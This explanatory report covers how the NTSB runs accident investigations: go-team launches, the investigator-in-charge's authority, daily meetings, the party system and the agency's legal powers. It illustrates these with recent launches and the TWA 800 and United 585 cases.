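The investigator's first job was to find the incident commander, the local official in charge of the emergency response. The investigator would tell the commander when the team should arrive. The commander's people also needed to know what the flight recorders looked like and where to find them, since they might come across the recorders first.

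After that the investigator had to photograph and film everything. These were often the only pictures of the scene taken before removing the bodies disturbed the wreckage. If rescuers had to move part of the aircraft to reach a survivor, the investigator worked with local officials to record what the rescuers had moved. The investigator also had to find out where any surviving crew members were and check that reporters were not too close to the wreckage.

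The appendix also barred the regional investigator from moving to "initiate your own investigation" or hiring any contractors without the investigator-in-charge's approval. The regional investigator could tell reporters only the team's arrival time and the names of the Board member, the public affairs officer and the investigator-in-charge, and was supposed to avoid saying even that much. These limits presumably keep the investigator-in-charge from inheriting early decisions that someone else made with very little information.

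The colleague on the phones might have to coordinate between headquarters and the local authorities for up to four hours. If the accident happens outside office hours, the first hour or so would probably take two people. Either of them could also be asked to help arrange toxicology tests for air traffic controllers and take custody of the samples.

Someone from the NTSB had to stay at the scene until the go-team took over, working in shifts if conditions were bad. If the site was too remote for anyone to stay, the investigator still had to make every effort to get there, partly to establish that the NTSB was in charge. When the team arrived, the regional investigator briefed the Board member and the investigator-in-charge and introduced them to the incident commander, making clear who now led the investigation. The regional investigator might then chair a working group, help in another way,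 or go home.

### Getting there, and who gets a seat

The team is supposed to travel together if it can, so that everyone starts with the same information. An FAA airplane is usually the best way to do that. Sumwalt found that it also let the team work during the flight, leave when it was ready, and land at airports that no airline serves. Otherwise the team flies on airlines. Sumwalt drove his own car to a few accidents. Investigators once walked to a fatal accident in the subway station beneath the NTSB's building, where smoke had filled a train.

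In 2002 the FAA used three types of jet to fly go-teams. A Cessna Citation or a Learjet could take five or six passengers, and a Gulfstream IV could take 16, or fewer on a very long flight. The manual's minimum passenger list was the investigator-in-charge, the Board member, the group chairmen, and one representative each from government affairs, public affairs and family assistance. If the two recorder specialists stayed in Washington, a full team of this kind came to 16 people, which would have left no room on the Gulfstream for anyone else, including the Board member's assistant.

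When the jet was small, officials had to choose who flew on it according to what each person needed to do in the first few hours. The structures and systems chairmen typically went first, to oversee work on the wreckage, along with the operations chairman, who had to deal with the airline and the pilots' union. With the investigator-in-charge and the Board member, that made five people, which filled the plane or left one seat. Trainees could not have a seat if space was short. Everyone else had to take the first available airline flight, rental car or train, and could be disciplined for arriving late to the opening meeting.

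Under the 2002 checklist, the investigator-in-charge starts at the airport before the flight, counting the team and checking that all the investigators are fit for duty and have the right clothes for the site. The investigator-in-charge then phones the regional investigator for the latest news, asks the FAA for air traffic control information, and decides during the flight how to split the team. The initial plan is to send the Board member and the people who will examine the aircraft to the wreckage, and everyone else to the hotel that serves as the command post.

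After landing, the investigator-in-charge gets a briefing from local officials and the regional investigator, may have to give a press conference, and asks whether anyone has found the recorders. The investigator-in-charge then goes to the wreckage to see how much work there is, check hazards and security, and order the collection of any evidence that won't last. After that, the NTSB staff and the parties meet to open the investigation formally.

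### Four recent launches

The published details of four launches give some idea of how this works in practice.

| Accident | When it happened | How soon the NTSB was there | Staff sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midair collision over the Potomac, near Washington | Wednesday night, January 29, 2025 | Press conference at the airport on Thursday | Nearly 50 |
| Business jet crash in Statesville, North Carolina | Thursday, December 18, 2025, about 10:15 am | Team took off at about 5:30 pm the same day | 16 |
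| Charter jet crash in Palm Beach County, Florida | Sunday, November 1, 2026 | Board member briefed reporters on Monday | More than 20 |
| Riverboat collision in New Orleans | Friday, November 13, 2026, about 12:28 pm | Team due on Saturday morning | Unclear |

The Potomac collision is the largest of these but the least useful for judging how fast a team can travel. Nobody had to fly to the scene, because it was beside Reagan Washington National Airport, where the go-team of 2002 would have boarded an FAA airplane. By the next day the NTSB had nearly 50 people there, besides staff at headquarters and in its laboratories, according to the aviation news site Airways. The article gets the president and transportation secretary wrong, so the figure may not be exact. It also lists Bryce Banning as the investigator-in-charge and Todd Inman as the Board member on scene.

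On that first full day, the recorders were still underwater. Investigators focused on perishable evidence and began reviewing a large package of air traffic control information from the FAA. Many of the victims' families were still on their way. A week later, on February 6, crews lifted the Army helicopter out of the river, according to the NTSB's annual report for 2025.

Inman listed the working groups at a news conference, according to Fortune's *The NTSB will investigate the Washington D.C. plane crash. Here’s how* (2025). They covered the standard specialties of operations, structures, powerplants, systems, air traffic control and survival factors, and a separate group covered the helicopter. Human performance was part of the operations, air traffic control and helicopter groups, which makes sense because an error by either crew or by a controller could have contributed to the collision.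 The specialties are fixed in advance, but the NTSB can rearrange the groups to suit an accident.

A Cessna 550 crashed in Statesville while returning to land soon after takeoff. The team left Washington Dulles Airport a little over seven hours later, led by Dan Baker, who had investigated aviation accidents for more than 25 years. The NTSB expected the work at the scene to take about a week. Its announcement, NTSB (2025), lists experts in systems, recorders, powerplants, drones and family assistance among the 16 people on the team's plane. Specialists in operations, air traffic control and weather supported the investigation from Washington.

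That division is nearly the reverse of the 2002 manual's in two respects. Someone with expertise in recorders traveled, and the operations specialist, who would have had one of the first seats in 2002, did not. One likely reason is that a business jet often has no airline or pilots' union behind it, so the operations specialist may have had nobody to meet urgently at the scene. Investigators can also easily get tracking data and weather records from a distance, but not an engine. Sixteen was also the capacity of the FAA's largest jet in 2002, but that may only be a coincidence, since the announcement doesn't identify the airplane that carried the team.

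The seven hours between the crash and the takeoff are harder to explain. If the two-hour target still applies, packing and getting to the airport would account for less than a third of that time. The rest must have gone to hearing about the accident, deciding to launch, choosing the team and finding an airplane, but the NTSB hasn't published how long each step took. Having specialists on call clearly helps, but it removes only one of several possible delays.

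The Florida accident matches the manual's example of icing and perhaps its example of a malfunction. The crew of a Learjet 60 told controllers they were in clear ice and turbulence and asked to climb. Shortly after they got permission, the copilot sent a mayday call reporting a sudden loss of altitude and excessive speed. The jet crashed about a minute later, killing all nine people aboard. At Monday's briefing, Board member Thomas Chapman mentioned evidence that the aircraft had partly broken up in the air, according to AIN's *NTSB Investigation Begins at Florida Learjet Crash Site* (2026). Given these facts, the manual would call for an operations specialist, a weather specialist because of the ice, and structures and systems specialists because of the breakup. AIN reports that more than 20 investigators were at the scene by Tuesday but doesn't give their specialties.

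That is a large team for a small jet, and the site may be part of the reason. Wreckage lay across an area half a mile long and nearly as wide, among ball fields, businesses and homes. The lead investigator, Timothy Monville, expected the biggest obstacle to be removing the main wreckage from a crater in the road. The NTSB asked residents to report any pieces they found and not to move them.

In New Orleans, a tanker lost its steering and hit a docked riverboat, the American Heritage, which capsized 22 minutes later. All 190 people aboard survived, although 30 passengers and two police officers went to hospital. The NTSB announced the same day that it was sending a team. *Miracle on the Mississippi* (Schuler, 2026) and ABC News' *'Miracle': All rescued from capsized New Orleans riverboat in tanker collision* (2026) both reported that the team was expected by Saturday morning, less than a day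 after the collision. That is about as fast as the launch to Portland after the door plug blowout in 2024.

By Sunday evening investigators had recovered the tanker's voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of a flight recorder, and downloaded nine hours of data. ABC News' *Officials investigating steering of tanker in New Orleans riverboat collision* (2026) reports that Bart Barnum, a senior marine investigator, told a news conference the rudder had stuck to starboard, but he did not yet know why. He said the recorder had picked up the tanker's whistle, radio warnings and orders to drop the anchors. Board member John DeLeeuw also spoke there for the agency.

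The port's governing board acted faster than the NTSB. Within hours of the collision, it sued the tanker's owner and asked a federal court to seize and sell the ship, which was one of the most important pieces of evidence.

### How far the staff can stretch

These launches suggest that the NTSB can still get a sizable team to a major accident in the United States within about a day. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle several accidents at once. The Florida and New Orleans accidents were 12 days apart, so different people would have been on call. Different offices also handled them, and the two investigations probably needed the same people only where they used specialists that all the offices share.

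A major launch can take a large share of the NTSB's small staff. Fifty people would be about one in eight of its employees. The 20 or more in Florida would be about a sixth of the aviation office if they all belonged to it, though some probably came from elsewhere in the agency. The NTSB launched 242 times in 2025, or between four and five times a week. Most of those launches must have been far smaller than these four, and many probably involved a single investigator.

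Board members are now scarcer than specialists. The Board had five members at the time of the Potomac collision, but only three when Chapman went to Florida and DeLeeuw to New Orleans. If three members share the duty evenly, each would be on call one week in three. A team could still launch without a Board member, because the 2002 manual covers press briefings without one, and NTSB rules allow the investigator-in-charge or a public affairs representative to release facts at the scene.

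During the federal government shutdown in the fall of 2025, the NTSB warned that it would not be able to livestream its November 18 Board meeting if the government was still closed (Progressive Railroading, 2025). This is evidence that the shutdown cut the agency's public communications, but not that it made travel harder for investigators.

The strain on the NTSB is clearest in the work that a launch may displace. The agency's annual report for 2025 has a 20-page appendix of required investigations that it does not complete, an issue GAO examined in 2023. About 12 of those pages list freight train accidents in which nobody died but the damage exceeded the reporting limit. Another appendix lists investigations that have taken longer than they should.

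Go-teams don't explain all of this. The agency completed 18% more reports in 2025 than in 2024, even though it was also investigating the Potomac collision in 2025. And even with more staff, officials might not have investigated many of those freight accidents if they saw little to learn from them. But a specialist who spends a week at a crash site isn't writing reports on earlier accidents, and the NTSB does not publish how much of its investigators' time goes to launches.

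## What the investigator-in-charge does and decides

Once a go-team reaches an accident, one career investigator, the investigator-in-charge, runs the investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) authorizes the investigator-in-charge to "organize, conduct, control, and manage the field phase", even when a Board member is present. The investigator-in-charge also supervises everyone working on the investigation at the scene, including airline and manufacturer employees, and manages the case until the NTSB adopts a report.

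The NTSB's 2002 manual, which is staff guidance and not a binding rule, describes the investigator-in-charge as the senior person on the scene. So the investigator-in-charge, a career employee, decides what investigators do with the wreckage even when a presidential appointee is present.

### Other people who may seem to be in charge

A visitor to a major accident could easily mistake several other people for the leader.

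| Role | Who holds it | What that person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Board member on scene | A presidential appointee | What the NTSB tells the public at the scene; later, one vote on the findings |
| Group chairman | An NTSB specialist | One working group, its field notes and its reports |
| On-site commander | Usually the structures group chairman; at larger accidents, a second investigator-in-charge | Work at the wreckage, reporting to the investigator-in-charge |
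| Incident commander | A local official, such as a fire or police chief | The emergency response |
| Accredited representative | An official from a country that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft | That country's advisers |

The investigator-in-charge controls all the investigative work at the site, but not everything that happens there. The incident commander doesn't answer to the NTSB, which is not a first responder, and the agency's investigators have to collect evidence without getting in the way of the rescue. Before they go in, the incident commander has to make sure that responders have dealt with any hazardous material.

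Annex 13, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, provides for accredited representatives. If an Airbus crashed in the United States, France could send one, and Airbus engineers would work under that person instead of joining as a party. The accredited representative receives everything that the parties' coordinators receive, and the representative's government gets 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report.

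### Powers and limits

Under the federal rules and the 2002 manual, the investigator-in-charge:

- admits organizations as parties, and can restrict a party to specific information
- makes the final choice of who joins each working group, in coordination with its chairman
- decides who may have access to the wreckage, records and cargo
- can direct that an autopsy or other test take place
- approves most information that a party wants to release about the investigation
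- reviews and signs each group's field notes before the group can leave
- releases wreckage to its owner, in consultation with the director of aviation safety

Much of the investigator-in-charge's authority is the power to refuse. The checklist in the appendixes to the NTSB's manual advises the investigator-in-charge to be selective about parties, because any admitted as a courtesy will "become an administrative burden". The manual also advises caution about releasing wreckage, because the NTSB loses custody once the owner signs for it. It is often better to store the wreckage in case someone needs to look at it again.

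The investigator-in-charge cannot order a public hearing and, under the 2002 manual, needs written authority from the chair to issue a subpoena. Group chairmen have supervisors in Washington who must approve their reports, so the investigator-in-charge directs people who also answer to other managers.

The most important limit on the investigator-in-charge's authority is that the Board members decide the probable cause in a major case. The investigator-in-charge helps draft a proposed cause, and the members then vote on it. They can adopt the staff's report, change it, or send it back for more investigation or rewriting.

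### The organizational meeting

The investigation formally opens with an organizational meeting, usually in a hotel. For a large airliner accident, the manual recommends a room for 100 to 150 people. The meeting should start as soon as practicable, but not before the key parties arrive, which may mean waiting until morning if the team lands at night. Work at the scene stops until after the meeting, although an NTSB employee stays at the site if search and recovery is still going on.

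The investigator-in-charge begins by asking reporters, attorneys and anyone else without a technical role, such as an airline accountant, to leave. Everyone who remains signs a roster with their name and employer. The investigator-in-charge then goes over the basic facts, such as the type of flight, the number of deaths and the condition of the crew.

The investigator-in-charge then gives a prepared opening speech about the rules. Each party must name one coordinator who can make decisions for the organization and whom the investigator-in-charge can reach at any time. Parties may not name assistant coordinators or co-coordinators. Participants must stay with their groups for the whole on-scene phase, and the manual allows substitutes only in extreme situations. The investigator-in-charge also warns participants about the dangers of the site, which may include pressurized oxygen bottles, sharp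 metal and blood-borne viruses, and about the psychological effects of working around the dead.

The Board member may then speak briefly before the investigator-in-charge and the group chairmen assign people to groups. Party coordinators propose candidates, but the NTSB checks the candidates' qualifications and keeps the groups as small as the work allows. In matters related to the accident, each participant's first responsibility is now to the working group, not their employer. For example, an airline mechanic in the systems group has to follow the group chairman's schedule, even if the airline wants the mechanic back.

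The NTSB's 2024 guide for companies still describes an organizational meeting where the agency designates parties and defines the groups, followed by a progress meeting every evening.

### One working day

The investigator-in-charge starts the day at about 7 am with a meeting for NTSB staff only. Staff can raise problems they would be reluctant to mention in front of the parties, and the investigator-in-charge can pass on messages from headquarters.

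The party coordinators come in at 7:30 or 7:45. The investigator-in-charge explains any unfamiliar procedures and tries to find out whether the parties are getting along and are satisfied with the investigation. Both meetings are meant to deal with small problems before they disrupt the work.

The investigator-in-charge should visit the wreckage during the day, preferably twice, to check on progress, security and working conditions. Between visits, the on-site commander calls with any difficulties. The 2002 manual makes the investigator-in-charge responsible for paying vendors and warns against accidentally paying for the coffee. At the command post, the investigator-in-charge may also need to rent a photocopier or query a hotel bill.

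Toward evening, each group reviews its field notes, and the investigator-in-charge contacts the groups working on the flight recorders in Washington. The first progress meeting starts at about 6 pm. The checklist suggests moving the meetings to 5 pm after two days and to 4 pm after that, because people become tired and stressed.

At the progress meeting, each group chairman takes five to ten minutes to present the day's main facts, the next day's plans and any help the group needs. With ten groups, the reports alone would take 50 to 100 minutes. The party coordinators and the Board member can then comment.

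Under the 2002 manual, the press briefing follows the progress meeting. The investigator-in-charge goes over the high points with the Board member and the public affairs officer, and points out anything unconfirmed. They also try to predict what reporters will ask. For example, if the Board member mentions drug testing, reporters may want to know whether the NTSB suspects the pilots. The NTSB's current web page for reporters lists the daily briefing for mid or late afternoon, so it may now often come before the progress meeting.

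The investigator-in-charge also has to brief headquarters every day and send a written report every night. The manual recommends allowing at least an hour for the briefing and finding somewhere private, such as a hotel room. Managers in Washington hear what each group has found, ask questions and offer help. A day that began at 7 am could easily last 14 hours.

### Why progress meetings exclude analysis

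Group chairmen can report facts at a progress meeting, but the manual bars questions about what those facts imply and any discussion of the accident's cause. For example, if the systems group has found a seized hydraulic pump, its chairman can describe the pump's condition and say when the group will test it. If the airline's coordinator asks whether the pump made the plane uncontrollable, the chairman shouldn't answer.

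Progress meetings don't discuss causes, partly because the parties participate directly only in fact-finding, as the NTSB's form for them explains. Many people at a meeting work for companies that the final report could criticize. If the meeting discussed causes, each company would have a reason to argue that the cause lay elsewhere, and the discussion could take up the evening.

The facts reported at the meeting can also reach the press and the victims' families within hours, and a guess made in front of 100 people would be hard to retract. Avoiding guesses probably helps the investigators too, since a group that thinks it already knows the cause may look less carefully for other evidence.

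The rule has a drawback, because the engineer who designed the pump may best understand why it seized. The NTSB gets some of that knowledge in other ways. After follow-up work such as an engine teardown, the manual suggests asking group members for their opinions about conclusions and corrective actions. Parties can also submit their own proposed findings and probable cause later in the investigation. The NTSB therefore receives the parties' analysis mostly in writing and after the facts are on record.

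The field notes are the first version of that record. Each group keeps one official set, and every member must sign it before leaving the scene. A member who disagrees with any part must explain why in writing. Otherwise, the NTSB assumes the member accepts the notes as accurate and complete. A signature from a manufacturer's own engineer makes it harder for the manufacturer to dispute a measurement a year later.

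### How disagreements are settled

The manual sets out who should handle a dispute at each stage. For example, an engineer from an engine manufacturer might object to how the powerplants group plans to take an engine apart.

1. The engineer tries to resolve it with the group chairman.
2. If that fails, the engineer tells the manufacturer's coordinator, and the group chairman tells the investigator-in-charge.
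3. The investigator-in-charge and the coordinator try to agree on an answer.
4. If they can't, they take the dispute to the chief of the Major Investigations Division.
5. The director of aviation safety or another senior manager makes the final decision.

The Board member on scene, who will later vote on the case, has no part in these steps and so stays out of arguments about the evidence. The process also lets a party challenge the investigator-in-charge without having to change that person's mind.

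The group chairman can reject a member's comments on the group's later factual report. The member's party can then complain to the chairman's supervisor or to the aviation office's director or deputy director. If it is still unhappy, it can write to the investigator-in-charge, and its letter goes into the public docket, where anyone can read it.

### From the scene to the final report

The on-scene phase is a small part of the job. After the team returns to Washington, the investigator-in-charge holds a work planning meeting with the group chairmen and their managers. They agree on the main issues, the remaining tests and interviews, the type of report and the deadlines. Within 20 days of returning, the investigator-in-charge drafts a memo recommending whether to hold a public hearing. The memo includes the views of the parties and of the Board member who was at the scene. The Board then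 votes on whether to hold the hearing.

If there is a hearing, the investigator-in-charge usually organizes it and leads the panel of NTSB specialists who question the witnesses. A Board member presides. In 2002, hearings typically took place four to eight months after the accident and covered about five safety issues.

Each group chairman writes two reports. The factual report draws on the field notes, and group members can comment on a draft. The analysis report explains what the facts mean for the probable cause and stays inside the NTSB. The investigator-in-charge has to notice when the groups' findings conflict, when nobody is covering an issue, and when two groups are doing the same work. For example, if maintenance training becomes an issue, the structures, systems and maintenance records groups might examine it together.

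The parties check the facts one last time in a technical review. They can challenge the factual reports and suggest further lines of investigation, but the review again excludes analysis. They then have 30 days to submit their own conclusions.

A professional report writer usually drafts the final report. The investigator-in-charge helps the writer fill gaps and resolve conflicts, and identifies disagreements among the staff before senior managers review the draft. The manual treats consensus as a goal but not a requirement. The memo sent to Board members with the draft outlines any remaining staff disagreements.

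Board members should have at least two weeks to read the draft before the public meeting. The investigator-in-charge opens the staff's presentation and should expect to answer every question. Staff rehearse at least twice and have an internal guide called "How to Survive a Board Meeting".

### A case one person can handle

Most investigations involve almost none of this. In some, staff only review the evidence and close the case without traveling, according to the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the notice that introduced the current rules. Class 4 cases often work this way.

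Suppose a private pilot runs out of fuel, lands in a field and walks away. The investigator-in-charge might interview the pilot by phone and ask an FAA inspector to photograph the aircraft and check the tanks. The investigator-in-charge can designate an FAA employee, who then has the same authority as an NTSB investigator. There would probably be no working groups to coordinate, no command post and no daily press briefing. An office director can approve the result, so the Board members don't have to discuss it.

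The investigator-in-charge has the same formal role in large and small cases, but in a small case one person may both gather and analyze the facts, with far fewer people checking the work. That seems reasonable for an accident caused by an empty fuel tank, but it is riskier if the case turns out to be more complicated than it looked.

### Why one career investigator stays to the end

In a major investigation, the NTSB divides the evidence among working groups, and no group sees all of it. The weather group may know about ice that would explain an oddity in the flight data. Someone has to put such findings together and settle conflicts over people, time and wreckage. Although a committee could do this, a single leader leaves the parties fewer people to lobby and can decide quickly at the scene, where decisions often can't wait for a meeting.

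The leader should also stay with the investigation after the on-scene work ends, because written notes can't record everything. Someone who watched the wreckage come out of a crater may remember a detail that seemed irrelevant at the time. The checklist calls for the investigator-in-charge to keep a single notebook from the first notification to the end of the Board meeting. Staying also makes the leader accountable, because an investigator who releases the wreckage too early may have to explain that decision to the Board in public a year later.

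None of these duties requires the leader to be a career employee. The best reason to choose one over a Board member is that Board members vote on the report. A member who had led the investigation would be judging their own work, and the others might hesitate to criticize it. Board members may also leave before an investigation ends. President Trump removed Todd Inman, the Board member at the scene of the Potomac collision, only weeks after the Board voted on the case. If the investigation had taken 15 months, Inman would have left before it finished.

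Having a career investigator lead makes continuity more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because career investigators leave too. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* attributes the agency's shrinking staff to a hiring freeze, retirements and other departures, and the agency expected to lose more people in fiscal year 2026.

### Why someone else speaks to the press

Having a separate spokesperson gives the investigator-in-charge time to supervise the work while a Board member meets families and elected officials and gives interviews. It is also risky for the leader to speculate in public. An investigator who has hinted on television that the pilots made a mistake may find it harder to change course when the engine data suggests another cause, and the pilots' union may stop trusting the investigation.

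The 2002 manual carefully separates the investigator-in-charge's job from the Board member's. The investigator-in-charge attends the briefing but should keep a neutral expression, because reporters may look for clues in it. Investigators must not interrupt, even if the Board member gets a fact wrong, unless the member has told them to. The investigator-in-charge and the Board member should agree in advance on how to handle a mistake.

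The investigator-in-charge may have to brief the press when no Board member travels. The manual includes safe phrases for this, such as "It is much too early to tell at this point".

Robert Sumwalt's premature announcement of the death on Southwest Airlines flight 1380 shows how much one sentence can matter. He made it before his team had left Washington. In his article for Informa Markets, he recalls that someone then showed him a Twitter post saying Southwest's stock had dropped immediately after he spoke.

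Having a separate spokesperson didn't prevent this mistake, since Sumwalt was the spokesperson. The usual check for unconfirmed facts might not have caught it either, because what he said was true and the problem was who already knew. The episode is better evidence for careful preparation than for splitting the jobs. If anything, splitting them adds a risk, since the spokesperson may know less than the investigator-in-charge.

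Even so, splitting the roles probably limits the damage from such a mistake. Sumwalt could deal with the consequences while the investigator-in-charge prepared for the scene, and nothing he had said committed the investigators to a theory of the accident. If the investigator-in-charge had made the mistake, the same person would have had to calm the airline and then ask for its cooperation a few hours later. The arguments about time and speculation justify having two people, provided that before every briefing they go over both the facts and who has already heard them.

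### Overload and dependence on one person

The obvious objection is that this is too much work for one person. The manual's answer is to hand parts of it to others:

- At larger accidents, a second investigator-in-charge acts as the on-site commander.
- A backup investigator-in-charge or a colleague in the same division enters the accident in the agency's databases and drafts the first internal memo.
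- An assistant investigator-in-charge may help with the daily family briefings.
- Temporary office staff can answer the phones, and a hearing assistant can handle the arrangements for a public hearing.

These roles remove a good deal of routine work, but the investigator-in-charge still has to understand every group's findings. The people who fill the roles also come from the same small staff. A second investigator-in-charge at the scene isn't available to lead another investigation, so this solution works worst when the agency is busiest.

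A more serious objection is that one person's mistake or absence could damage the whole investigation. The second investigator-in-charge offers some protection, because that person knows both the job and the site and would have less to learn than a backup who stayed in Washington. The checklist also calls for a shared electronic folder that other investigators and supervisors can search, which would help a replacement catch up.

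An investigator-in-charge's bad judgment is harder to guard against than their absence, because the people who notice it may be junior to them. But the investigator-in-charge reports to headquarters every day, parties can take a dispute to higher managers, and senior staff review the draft report before the Board votes. After the vote, a party or another person with a direct interest can petition the NTSB to reconsider its findings if they have new evidence or can show that the analysis was wrong. Under the manual, someone who did not work on the original investigation normally handles the response, if the agency has enough staff.

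These checks work better on conclusions than on decisions at the scene, because the Board can rewrite a probable cause but can't recover lost evidence, such as ice that melted before anyone photographed it.

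## How companies take part and how investigators get evidence

After an accident, companies whose work may have caused it hold much of the evidence. The airline has the maintenance records, and the manufacturer has the drawings and test results. The NTSB can demand all of this, but its staff have to know what to ask for and how to read it. So the agency fills its working groups largely with these companies' employees, an arrangement it calls the party system.

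A company facing expensive lawsuits may not look very hard for evidence against itself. The NTSB relies on a signed agreement to keep parties honest, and on legal powers it can use if the agreement fails.

### Why the NTSB needs the companies

In a speech to aviation lawyers, *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman* (1998), the NTSB's then chairman gave the main reason for letting companies take part. The agency had about 400 employees, and Hall doubted that it could finish its investigations in a reasonable time without either outside specialists or far more money. A few pilots and engineers could once explain almost any crash, but by 1998 aircraft controls, navigation and air traffic control had become too complicated for that. The agency has hardly grown since, and aircraft are at least as complex now.

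More money would solve only part of the problem. An engineer who has spent ten years on one rudder mechanism knows things about it that no generalist does. The NTSB could hardly employ a specialist like that for every part of every aircraft, since most of them would wait years for an accident involving their part.

Taking part also lets parties fix problems sooner. If an engine manufacturer's engineer sees a cracked part in the wreckage, the company can start checking other engines long before the final report. The guidance attached to the *Certification of Party Representative*, the NTSB form that party representatives sign, describes this as a secondary purpose of the system.

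### Who may join, and who may not

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a party must have had employees, activities or products involved in the accident, and it must be able to supply qualified technical people. After an airliner crash, the parties might include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, the pilots' union and the airport. The investigator-in-charge chooses the parties, and no company has a right to be one.

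The rules also restrict whom a party can send. If possible, it should not send anyone directly involved in the accident, so an airline would not normally send the mechanic who last worked on the plane. The NTSB almost never accepts outside consultants, because it wants people who know the company's own products and procedures.

No one who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers can represent a party. The NTSB also excludes reporters and most nontechnical executives. Victims' families cannot be parties either, so they cannot send their own engineers, even though an airline that expects them to sue can send its engineers.

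The FAA is an exception to the rule that nobody has a right to take part. The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to include the Secretary of Transportation in an aircraft investigation whenever the Secretary's duties make that necessary, and the FAA fills this role. It does so because it is the agency that can order airlines to inspect or ground other aircraft if the wreckage reveals a defect they may share. The Coast Guard has a similar right in marine investigations, according to the guidance for parties.

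FAA representatives don't have to sign the party form, but they must follow the same restrictions. The FAA can collect information directly from the companies for its own purposes, including enforcement, as long as it shares what it learns with the NTSB and doesn't interfere with the investigation. The FAA takes no part in determining the probable cause, which keeps it from judging its own oversight.

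### What a party agrees to

By signing the form, a representative accepts that:

- the party will withhold nothing relevant from the NTSB
- its people will follow the NTSB's directions
- they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit
- they and their employer will follow the limits on releasing information
- in any later lawsuit over the accident, the company will not claim that information it received through the investigation is privileged

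The promise about lawsuits is the hardest to enforce. The form includes an acknowledgment that parties may eventually use the facts in court, and an engineer who has spent a week with the wreckage will still remember it when the company's lawyers call.

Companies often review their own procedures after an accident. A party that does so must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. The company must mark any findings that are legally privileged, and the NTSB then decides whether the investigation requires making them public. A party may share investigative information with employees who need it to fix a safety problem, but it must tell the investigator-in-charge about any resulting change before making it.

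The restrictions on public comment are tighter. In its 2024 guide for companies, the NTSB gives the rule of thumb that a company can generally say after an accident whatever it could have said the day before. For example, an airline can give the date of the aircraft's last major inspection, but it can't claim that the aircraft had no maintenance problems relevant to the accident. A manufacturer can't insist that its equipment played no part. The NTSB wants to be the only source of news about the investigation and to keep one party's comments from provoking another to respond in public.

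### The powers behind the agreement

A company can't avoid the investigation by refusing to become a party. The table shows the NTSB's main powers in the Code of Federal Regulations. These regulations implement the authority Congress gave the agency, including its inspection and testing powers under 49 U.S.C. 1134.

| Power | What investigators can do | Limit or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Enter any property where the accident happened or where wreckage lies | The accident must fall under the NTSB's authority |
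| Records | Inspect, photograph or copy records and correspondence of any date, including medical records | The NTSB must give a company at least 10 days' notice before publishing material the company has marked as a trade secret |
| Wreckage | Take possession of it and decide who has access | The NTSB releases it once it has no further need for it |
| Testing | Decide when and how anyone tests evidence or extracts data | In highway and rail cases, tests should disrupt transportation services as little as practicable |
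| Witnesses | Question anyone who knows something relevant | A witness may bring one representative |
| Subpoena | Demand testimony, documents or personal electronic devices | If the recipient refuses, the NTSB has to ask a federal court to enforce it |

Control of testing is probably the most important of these for a technical investigation. A manufacturer may have the only laboratory that can take its component apart safely, but it is not allowed to do the work early or alone. Some tests destroy the evidence, so nobody could repeat them to check the result.

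The rule about witnesses' representatives protects employees from their employers as well as from investigators. A representative can be a lawyer, but can't answer for the witness or argue for the company's interests. An investigator can remove a representative who tries to do either.

The NTSB's investigation also takes priority over those of other federal agencies under 49 U.S.C. 1131, so the NTSB gets first access to the wreckage and witnesses. Other agencies can still investigate and question the companies directly, but they are supposed to coordinate with the investigator-in-charge. The statute excludes major marine casualties from this priority rule and gives the NTSB no priority over private lawsuits, such as the New Orleans port's suit over the riverboat collision.

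The agency's power to punish is much weaker. It can impose civil penalties only for violations of a few of the laws that govern its investigations, and in 2022 the maximum was $1,850, a trivial amount for an airline or aircraft manufacturer. A company has more to fear from a court order or from losing its place in the investigation.

Even with a subpoena, investigators may miss evidence they don't know exists. They can easily demand a crashed aircraft's maintenance log, because they know there is one, but they may never ask for an old engineering study that nobody has told them about.

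### When the FBI takes the lead

If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must give the lead to the FBI. The NTSB can continue its own investigation, but it no longer has priority in getting evidence.

A lesser step applies when a federal law enforcement agency only suspects a crime. Once the agency notifies the NTSB, the two must ensure that investigators preserve any evidence of the crime. Congress added both provisions in 2000.

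A bomb clearly meets the test for the NTSB to hand over the lead. The answer is less clear if a repair company falsified inspection records but never wanted a crash. The falsification was intentional and criminal, and it may have caused the accident. But a criminal investigation of a company doesn't automatically take the lead away from the NTSB. The Department of Justice was investigating Boeing during the door plug investigation, and the NTSB kept leading the investigation into why the plug came off.

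### Using the NTSB's work in court

A court deciding a claim for damages can't admit the NTSB's final accident report as evidence, including its finding of probable cause, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Either side can therefore argue for a different cause, and the jury won't hear that the NTSB disagreed.

Courts have read the bar narrowly, applying it to the Board's determinations but not to the factual reports that individual investigators write. For example, a jury may well learn that investigators found a seized pump, but not that the NTSB blamed it for the crash. The agency also has to make most of its investigative records public.

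These rules give companies less reason to try to influence the Board's finding of probable cause, since a company can't lose a damages case simply because of how the Board voted. Companies still have plenty of reason to try to influence the factual findings, which they help develop as parties to the investigation.

### The case against letting companies in

TWA flight 800 gave critics of the party system a strong example. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators wanted to know whether air conditioning equipment near the center fuel tank could have helped create flammable vapor inside it. According to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), Boeing, a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving this theory.

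Boeing had a study of vapor problems on 747s, but the NTSB went without it. It took three years, a Senate subcommittee chairman, GAO and a freedom of information request to get the company to acknowledge and release the study. Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civilian and military divisions. That may be true, since its employees had discussed the study at a conference on the military version of the aircraft, and a company hiding a study would be unlikely to do that.

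In an earlier case, United Airlines flight 585 crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people. Investigators suspected either wind or the rudder. While Boeing and United were examining the rudder system, important parts went missing for months before turning up at a United facility in San Francisco. The NTSB accepted that this was an honest mistake. Then the two companies found rudder problems on another 737 during routine maintenance and ran tests before telling the NTSB, which criticized them publicly.

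Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led working groups, told Salon that he had encountered delays, shading or misleading statements from party members "all the time". His experience inside the system gives the claim some weight, but it is weaker evidence than the two cases because he was a private investigator by then and the article gives no examples.

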